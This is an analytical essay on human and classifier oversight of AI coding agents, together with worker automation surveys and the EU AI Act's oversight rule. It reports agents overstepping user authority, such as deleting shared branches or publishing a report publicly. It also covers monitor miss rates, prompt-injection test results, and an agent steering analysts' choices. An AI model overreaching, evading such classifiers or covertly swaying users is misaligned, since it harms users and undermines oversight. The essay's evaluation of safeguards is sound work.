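Most tool calls never reach the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program lets through calls that only read, calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, and edits inside the project folder, which are easy to review and reverse. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

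The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

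Much of the classifier's task is to determine what the user has agreed to. Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine and the deletion can't be undone. In an incident inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped the agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after it had failed to upload the report to an internal drive.

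When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. Claude Code resumes asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Like the office assistant Friday, it follows a planned sequence of asking and acting, but it asks the user last.

Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, has made a similar change. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a classifier that is now the default for new users, while existing users have to turn it on. Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides. This helps when the agent wants to run a script, because the command looks the same whether the script is harmless or deletes everything. Anthropic's classifier can see a script's contents only if the agent wrote the script during the session. But opening files may expose Cursor's classifier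 to text written by an attacker, which Anthropic's design avoids.

Cursor's classifier rarely interrupts users. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses or how many of its blocks are mistakes, so these figures don't establish whether it protects users.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, also has a mode called Auto-review. Its Full Access mode is what Anthropic treats as the counterpart of its own bypass mode. All three companies therefore offer a setting between asking the user for approval and skipping approval entirely.

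### What users choose

When Manual was the default, users who wanted more automation had to select it, so logs from that time are fairly good evidence of what users preferred.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the rise to users gradually coming to trust the product and adjusting it to their taste.

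Selection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted more automation from the start, and those who disliked working this way may have stopped long before reaching 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are consistent with the figures, since the rate nearly doubled but remained low.

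Interrupting an agent is a poor safeguard against a dangerous command because it may come too late to save the files, whereas a user in Manual mode can stop the command before it runs. Most people also don't seem to interrupt because of danger. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

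By June 2026, many users had allowed more than auto mode would. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. About half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, often broad enough to allow almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

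These choices show that many people dislike the prompts, but not that they wanted no check at all. For a long time, the alternatives were to turn the prompts off or to set up a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to configure. Auto mode suits people who want safety with few interruptions. Now that it is the default, however, its popularity is weaker evidence of what people want.

The users who kept the prompts approved 97% of them. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users click without reading. It may be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to show them commands they should reject.

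### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

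| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6%, and the classifier caught 89.0%. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added little more than half a percentage point to the classifier's rate.

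The testers added so little partly because they caught few commands and partly because the classifier also caught most of those. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, instead of 6.

In real work the human check would look even worse, because dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people like these testers would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command that the classifier had missed, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds a prompt.

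The result depends on how carefully people review. A reviewer who stopped half of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%, which could be well worth the effort when the agent works on a hospital's live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones that customers use).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people stop responding to something that keeps recurring. However, testers who click fastest also get through the most prompts, so the later figure may come from a less careful group.

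Testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so habituation within a session can't be the main problem. This weakens the case for a popular compromise, keeping the prompts but showing fewer of them. Going by these figures, a user who saw only a handful of prompts per session might still catch no more than 17% of dangerous commands, unless the prompts also included more explanation of what could go wrong.

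The testers may have been less careful than ordinary developers, since their own work wasn't at risk. A developer also knows the project, so she can tell when a folder with an unremarkable name holds the only copy of something. But people tend to try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and many ordinary users have already spent months approving prompts, which may make them less careful.

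Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the study it designed, because it sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer tasks. The gap between 13.6% and 89.0% is too large for modest changes in the design to reverse. But using clearly dangerous commands probably favoured the classifier, which has more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting shared data. The classifier has more difficulty with requests whose limits are unclear.

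### Harmless actions that the classifier blocks

The testers' experiment gave the classifier no harmless commands to judge, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The tested classifier's catch rate therefore needs to be read together with its false override rate on harmless actions.

Anthropic measured this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, using the version of the classifier it described when auto mode was new. It also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

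| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the wrongly blocked actions from 850 in 10,000 to 40, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many of the overreaching actions. If Anthropic had kept only the first stage, the agent would have kept getting stuck, and some users would have turned all the checks off. Choosing between the two rows means deciding how much safety to give up so that people will leave the checks on, much like choosing between a loud speed warning and a quiet one.

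Because the sample had only 52 actions, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it may treat a user's approval of a similar action earlier as permission for the new one. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found made something else worse.

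These figures allow a rough comparison with human review. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. A user who rejects 3% of prompts and catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions would stop one or two of them, along with about 299 safe actions. A classifier that catches 83% to 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones would stop eight or nine, along with about 40 safe actions. The comparison mixes different groups of people and versions of the software, so only the broad contrast is meaningful.

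However, most of those 299 rejections may not be mistakes. A user may reject a harmless command because she would rather do the job another way, and the classifier can't replace the approval prompt for that purpose. In auto mode she has to interrupt the agent instead, which may be one reason experienced users interrupt more.

A wrong block also does less harm than it might seem, because the agent usually tries something else and the user may never notice. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, right or wrong.

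### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of checking in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows in a live database. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

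These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the sessions in Manual may have been riskier to begin with. Auto mode was also still new and optional, so the people using it had sought it out. On the other hand, if auto mode sessions ran longer, as Anthropic intends them to, the agent had more chances to do harm in them.

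The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which caused serious harm. If the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. The real numbers may be very different, but a rate among flagged sessions doesn't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

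Flagged auto mode sessions looked better than manual ones, which makes it less likely that the classifier was letting through many disasters that human reviewers used to stop. This supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode is at least no worse than the average user clicking through prompts. It is weaker support for the claim that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). The most productive developers may have been the first to adopt auto mode, so the figure doesn't show how much more a developer would get done by switching.

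### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic paid for two outside tests of how well auto mode withstands deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so 7% is not an estimate for everyday use.

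The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in material an agent reads could make it harm its user. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each on several models.

| Agent and setting | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, no checks (average) | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

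This test provides little evidence about Anthropic's classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The reduction from 19.03% to 5.83% in Codex is better evidence that a second model helps, although that model is a competitor's. The comparison between companies may already be out of date, since OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both agents instead of the companies' products, which have further protections.

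The classifier did much worse in a stress test on requests that didn't make clear how much the agent was allowed to do. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority (81.0%) and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 that didn't (19.8%).

Some of those actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review. But even among the 160 actions of the kind it does check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases and used an older model, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. The test does suggest that the classifier is much better at recognizing obvious danger than at judging what a user has permitted when the permission is vague. Anthropic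 found examples of the same weakness in its own data.

None of these tests included a human reviewer judging the same ambiguous cases. The user has an advantage there because she knows what she meant. It might therefore be sensible to let the classifier block clear dangers on its own, and to ask the user when the danger is clear but her permission isn't. Auto mode does this only in part. It asks her after repeated blocks, and the agent sometimes asks after a single one, but she isn't notified when the classifier wrongly treats an action as authorised.

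### Whether people review plans better

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a command. Before any work begins, a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users know what they want from the project, so they can judge a plan even when they couldn't say what a shell command will delete.

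Users can reject plans often without catching mistakes in them, because they may have left something out of their request or changed their minds. Anthropic has not published an experiment in which it hid an error in a plan and counted how many people found it. Plans also leave out many of the commands the agent will later run, so an agent with a good plan can still delete a database.

A more basic doubt is whether people judge an agent's proposals independently. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied this in an experiment published on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. They recruited 61 analysts with experience in working out cause and effect from data, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. Fifty used Claude Code, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

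The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme for its members. This involved four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and didn't tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

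The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The coin decided which option the agent supported, so the figure would have been about 50% without any influence. The same 86% would also result if the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with it half the time by chance (72 + 14 = 86). Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, from 81% (which farms to include) to 92% (how to measure productivity).

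Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who gave it more of the credit.

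Following the agent didn't harm the quality of the analysts' work, because both options were defensible, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after a good argument. Analysts with an agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for those who worked alone. Three of the 50 with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without one. The groups aren't comparable, though, because those who worked alone had chosen to and were less experienced on average.

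The researchers had also made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect, so everyday influence is probably weaker. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that approving a plan is an independent check. If the agent makes the same questionable choice in every plan and argues for it well, most of its users may come to think they made the choice themselves. A second human reviewer who worked with the same agent would be little help.

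The researchers suggest that agents present the case for both options, that agents ask for the specialist's view before giving their own, and that organisations specify which decisions people must make themselves. The second suggestion looks the weakest given their own results, since most analysts who had already stated a view dropped it when the agent disagreed. Asking first would at least leave a record that the specialist had changed her mind.

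The agent had less influence on the analysts' final recommendations than on their choices of method. When it had argued for covering all the farms, 54% of them recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it had argued for the narrower option. The gap was 72 percentage points for the choices of method but 18 for the recommendations, and with so few analysts the smaller gap could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the smaller influence to the cooperative's threshold for success, a 3% to 4% rise in productivity, which the analysts could compare with their results. A developer can set a similar standard by writing tests for the code before she asks the agent for a plan.

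## What workers want automated and what developers build

Software developers got agents that can do whole tasks before most other workers did, and many developers can choose how much to hand over. Accountants and court clerks are more likely to get whatever system their employer buys. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would want AI to do, and compared the answers with what AI experts thought possible.

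### How workers and experts rated the same tasks

The tasks came from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The researchers kept those that people do on a computer more than once a month. They recruited workers between January and May 2025 through LinkedIn and the online platforms Prolific and Upwork. Workers talked about their jobs in a recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves.

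For each task, workers first said how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They then answered the main question by rating how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The researchers chose this order so that people would consider the drawbacks first.

Another question used the researchers' Human Agency Scale, which rates how much a task needs a human. A higher number means a larger role for the person, the reverse of most automation scales.

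- **H1.** The AI does the task entirely on its own.
- **H2.** The AI needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3.** Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4.** The AI needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5.** The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Fifty-two AI experts, about half of them doctoral students, rated AI's ability at the time to do the same tasks. At least two experts rated each task.

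### What workers would hand over

Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Few averages were near either end of the scale, with 7.1% at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less. Tax preparers gave the highest rating, 5.00, to scheduling appointments with clients. Ratings could vary widely between tasks in the same occupation. Logistics analysts gave 4.33 to applying analytic methods to their operations, but only 1.50 to contacting vendors to ask what materials they have.

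Workers who rated a task 3 or higher could select reasons for wanting it automated. The most common was that automation would free up time for higher-value work (69.4% of these responses). The next two, at 46.6% each, were that the task was repetitive or tedious and that automation would improve the quality of their work. About a quarter called the task stressful or mentally draining.

Workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and for tasks whose automation might put them out of work (−0.22). In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3 for desired automation. One art director wanted AI to make the work less repetitive, but added, "No content creation."

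In the interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared for their jobs. That is about 13% and 6% of all workers interviewed, though Stanford University's *What workers really want from AI* (2025) reports the 45% and 23% as if they applied to everyone in the survey. The 13% and 6% probably understate how many workers had these worries, because the researchers asked only how people imagined using AI in their daily work.

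The ratings are much better evidence about workers in general than about particular tasks. Shao and colleagues calculate that differences between tasks account for only 5% of the variation in ratings that remains after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. Judging by the survey's totals, about seven people rated each task, and the perfect 5.00 came from at most ten tax preparers. With so few raters, only about a quarter of the variation in task averages would come from the tasks themselves, and the rest from who happened to answer.

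When the researchers repeated the calculation on 238 tasks for which workers agreed with each other and the average was far from the middle, the figure rose from 5% to about 40%. But choosing tasks this way would raise the figure even if people had answered at random, so the check is not very reassuring.

### Why so many chose an equal partnership

H3, equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), H2 was the most common choice in 35.6% of occupations, H4 in 16.3% and H1 in 1.9%. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

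Workers and experts gave the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers gave a higher level, meaning they saw more need for a human, for 47.5% of tasks, and a lower level for about a quarter. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers were two levels above the experts on 16.4% of tasks. Experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

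Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers the "desired" level, but they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a judgement about the task rather than a preference. Financial examiners mostly chose more human involvement than the experts did (H4 against H1). They may have wanted to stay involved, or they may have thought the job needed more human input than the experts recognised. Aerospace engineers mostly chose less human involvement than the experts did (H3 against H5), which is hard to explain as a desire for control.

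This also explains why workers were positive about complete automation for nearly half the tasks, yet H1 was the preferred level in hardly any occupation. When rating automation, workers were told to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, but when choosing a level, they had to judge how much help the AI would need. Many seem willing to hand over a task to a machine that works but doubt they will get one. If so, their preferred level should fall as AI improves, much as users of assistive robots would probably take over less often if the robots failed less.

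H3 also has a built-in advantage because it is defined as a partnership that outperforms either partner alone, which few people would turn down. But in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so the partnership that workers chose may not be available for many tasks.

The preference for shared work predates today's agents. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed Americans about 100 tasks from everyday life, the professions and AI research. Each person considered one task and chose between doing it without AI, leading with AI assistance, assisting an AI that leads, and full automation. The four options had no neutral midpoint, and the most common choice was to lead with AI assistance.

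None of the 100 tasks had an average that rounded to full automation. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because most averages came from five people, and at least three of them would have had to choose full automation for the average to round to it. People also agreed very little. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the tasks they disagreed on most.

Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI. People were less willing to delegate tasks that required social skills (a correlation of about −0.3) or creativity. Workers in the later survey likewise associated H5 with tasks that depend on communicating with other people. Lubars and Tan found no significant link between willingness to delegate and risk, although the surveys of drivers and of people choosing household robots did find one.

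### What start-ups and researchers work on

Shao and colleagues cross workers' desire for automation with the experts' ratings of capability to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Desire | Capability | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | High | High | 43.1% | Scheduling a tax preparer's appointments |
| Red Light | Low | High | 31.6% | Contacting vendors about available materials |
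| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | Creating production schedules |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | Tracing lost baggage |

Each example in the two low-desire zones pairs an occupation that Wladawsky-Berger lists for the zone with that occupation's lowest-rated task, so its placement is likely but not certain. The two high-desire zones together contain 55.8% of tasks, although only 46.1% of tasks averaged above 3. The difference is probably because the zones count an average of exactly 3 as high.

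To see where investment goes, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match tasks with 1,723 AI companies funded by Y Combinator, a large American investor in start-ups. They found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, and they present this as a critical mismatch between investment and what workers want.

But those two zones contain 44.2% of all tasks, so start-ups picking tasks at random would have chosen from them slightly more often than the real ones did. The figures suggest that start-ups pay little attention to workers' wishes rather than work against them. Stanford University makes the mismatch look larger by reporting the 41% as a share of tasks and concluding that much AI implementation is unwanted or technically impossible.

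The matching method also doesn't distinguish unwanted automation from welcome help. The language model assessed whether the people who do a task were a company's intended users, not whether the product would replace them. A start-up that sells graphic designers a better way to organise their files could therefore count as a match for a design task they want to keep doing themselves.

AI research looks better aligned with workers' wishes. The researchers applied a similar method to 1,222 papers about AI agents and found a greater concentration in the R&D Opportunity zone. However, the language model matched 1,169 of the papers (96%) to a single task of computer scientists, applying theoretical expertise to create or apply new technology, which would describe almost any paper on AI agents.

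The capability ratings are from early 2025, and AI agents have improved considerably since. In May 2026 Stanford SALT Lab announced JobBench, which tests agents on work that professionals want to delegate. Its results could replace experts' opinions with measured performance, but only for tasks people want to delegate. As capability rises, R&D Opportunity tasks move into the Green Light zone and Low Priority tasks move into the Red Light zone. About three quarters of tasks were already in one of those two zones in 2025. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, nearly all will be in these two zones, which differ only in whether workers want the tasks automated.

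### Wishes compared with use

What people say they want automated differs from what they use AI for. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with usage records from the chatbot Claude.ai for December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the chatbot's use.

The researchers conclude that usage data may miss needs that workers can't yet meet. This is plausible because many of the tasks workers most want automated involve keeping records or scheduling, and a chatbot that only writes replies can't book an appointment. But some of these occupations are small, and their members may not be allowed to put clients' data into a chatbot. A share of total use also doesn't show whether people gave Claude a whole task or worked through it with it step by step.

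In newer evidence from coding agents, developers who turned off all of Claude Code's approval prompts let it work alone for long stretches, whereas workers in most occupations said they expected a partnership or at least some human input. People may delegate more once they have a capable agent, or developers may delegate more only because they can test the result and undo a bad change more easily than a payroll clerk can.

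### How little control people need

People who ask for a partnership may want less control than the word suggests. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Participants predicted how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus for accuracy. They had access to a statistical model and knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average. Before starting, they had to choose between relying on the model and making all the forecasts themselves.

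In the first experiment, with 288 people in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points. The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could move the forecasts.

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
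| Up to 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| Up to 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| Up to 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. A limit of two points is very small when the model is off by 17.5, and people didn't use all of it. Those who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors overall, because more of them relied on the model instead of their own less accurate judgement.

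A third experiment tested whether the effect lasts after people gain experience. The 818 participants made ten forecasts, received feedback on their errors, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). People who could change it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. The adjustments did not make the forecasts noticeably better, so their main benefit was that people accepted the model.

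Having some control also seemed to make people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how poor these would have been, which may explain part of the gap.

Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the main result with a different forecasting task. They also found that people were still insensitive to the size of the limit when it restricted how many forecasts they could change. Both replications come from the same team. In another experiment, letting people adjust the forecasts raised their use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and of the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People are therefore reluctant to commit to advice they can't change, whether it comes from a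 person or a machine.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, dispute the general idea that people distrust algorithms, pointing to how widely people rely on them for directions, films and dates. The two positions are compatible, because in earlier work by Dietvorst's team, most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance but turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes.

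These findings don't show that two points of control would satisfy a nurse or an accountant. The participants were students and online workers who had at most a few dollars at stake, and the model performed better than they did. Professionals who have information the model lacks may need to make large corrections, and a tight limit on those corrections would then make the result worse.

Dietvorst and colleagues recommend that managers who want their employees to use algorithms let them make limited adjustments. That is good advice when the algorithm is better than the employees. But employees might also accept a mediocre system if they can make adjustments too small to affect the result, and they would feel much more in control than they were.

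### Whose preference should count at work

Ticket agents rated their desire to automate tracing lost baggage at 1.50, one of the two lowest ratings in the survey. An airline may still want software to do it because software costs less, and a passenger may need a suitcase traced at midnight, when no agent is on duty.

The airline can argue that it is responsible for the whole operation and that only it can compare the results. It knows how many suitcases the agents and the software each recover, and at what cost, while an agent knows mainly her own cases. Agents also have a personal stake in the decision, since people who fear for their jobs want less automation. If the airline keeps a slow process because its staff like it, passengers pay higher fares, and the staff may still lose their jobs if a competitor takes the passengers.

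But employers do not always prefer the most efficient option. Where a government taxes wages more heavily than machinery and software, a firm can save money by automating a job even when people do it just as well for the same cost before tax.

The agents can claim a say because they have to live with the decision. Stanford University quotes Yijia Shao, who led the survey, as saying that workers are "the ones most affected by these changes". A passenger deals with the baggage system once or twice in a lifetime, but an agent may use it every working day and lose skills, variety or her job because of it. She also knows things that job descriptions leave out, such as which connecting airport tends to send bags to the wrong carousel.

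Workers differ, however, in how much automation they want. In Shao's data, people with more than ten years' experience scored 0.23 points higher on the five-point scale than those with one or two, and the highest income group scored 0.69 points higher than the lowest. Senior staff may welcome automation more readily because they expect to keep the interesting work, so an employer who consults only them would get a misleading picture of what workers as a whole want.

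Customers also have a claim to a say in how much is automated, because they suffer many of the mistakes and rarely choose the system. They sometimes have reason to want less automation than the workers do. For example, court clerks rated having AI tell people when to appear in court at 4.33, but a wrong date that merely embarrasses the clerk may make someone miss the hearing and lose the case.

In one version of Lubars and Tan's survey, people imagined asking someone else to do the task, which is close to a customer's position. They, too, mostly wanted a human to lead with AI assistance. But customers seldom see how the work is done, so they are poorly placed to judge which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes. Their claim to a say is strongest on how reliable the result must be and whether they can reach a person when it is wrong.

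If several arrangements meet that standard at similar cost, the workers should have the most say in choosing between them, because the choice affects their days far more than anyone else's. An employer has good reason to overrule them when their preferred arrangement costs much more. The hardest case is when the cheapest arrangement that satisfies customers doesn't include the workers.

Surveys can't resolve that case, where employers could easily misuse them. The most common reason workers gave for wanting a task automated was to have more time for higher-value work. Employers decide whether workers get that work and could instead use the saved hours to cut staff, which workers have not agreed to by welcoming automation.

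## The human oversight rule in the EU AI Act

An employer that uses software to screen job applicants in the EU will soon have to put somebody in charge of overseeing it, whatever its managers, recruiters or applicants would prefer. The requirement comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisations that use them.

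### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies only to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* describes two kinds. The first is products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. The second is systems intended for use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that sorts CVs and software that scores borrowers. Systems in the eight areas can be exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm. Writing code is not on the list, so the maker of a coding agent can usually decide when the agent should ask for approval.

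A company can't avoid the rule by adding a human. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A CV sorter is high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every rejection.

### What providers and users must do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule in five paragraphs. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in safeguards, such as a stop button, or specify safeguards for the customer to put in place, such as a second reader for rejected applications. These must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", they must enable the overseer to:

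1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
5. stop the system safely.

The second item is weaker than the rest. An overseer can be fully aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Because they review the same software-proposed match, they may well make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the check where they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, fields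 in which a wrong match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, but Article 26 doesn't require their consent. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to help decide about them.

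### New dates and draft standards

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the eight areas, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. The new date for products is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

The draft guidelines of May 2026 help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but they don't cover how good its oversight has to be. They are not binding. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, a final version was expected before the duties begin.

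A technical standard could have more effect on the quality of oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, came out on 7 August and was open for comments until 7 October. DIN says the draft contains requirements and guidance mainly for providers and isn't specific to any sector. Once the EU publishes such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A standard for every sector can hardly set the same share of errors that human overseers must catch for both CV sorters and surgical robots, but it could require providers to measure that share.

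### One hiring tool at two levels of automation

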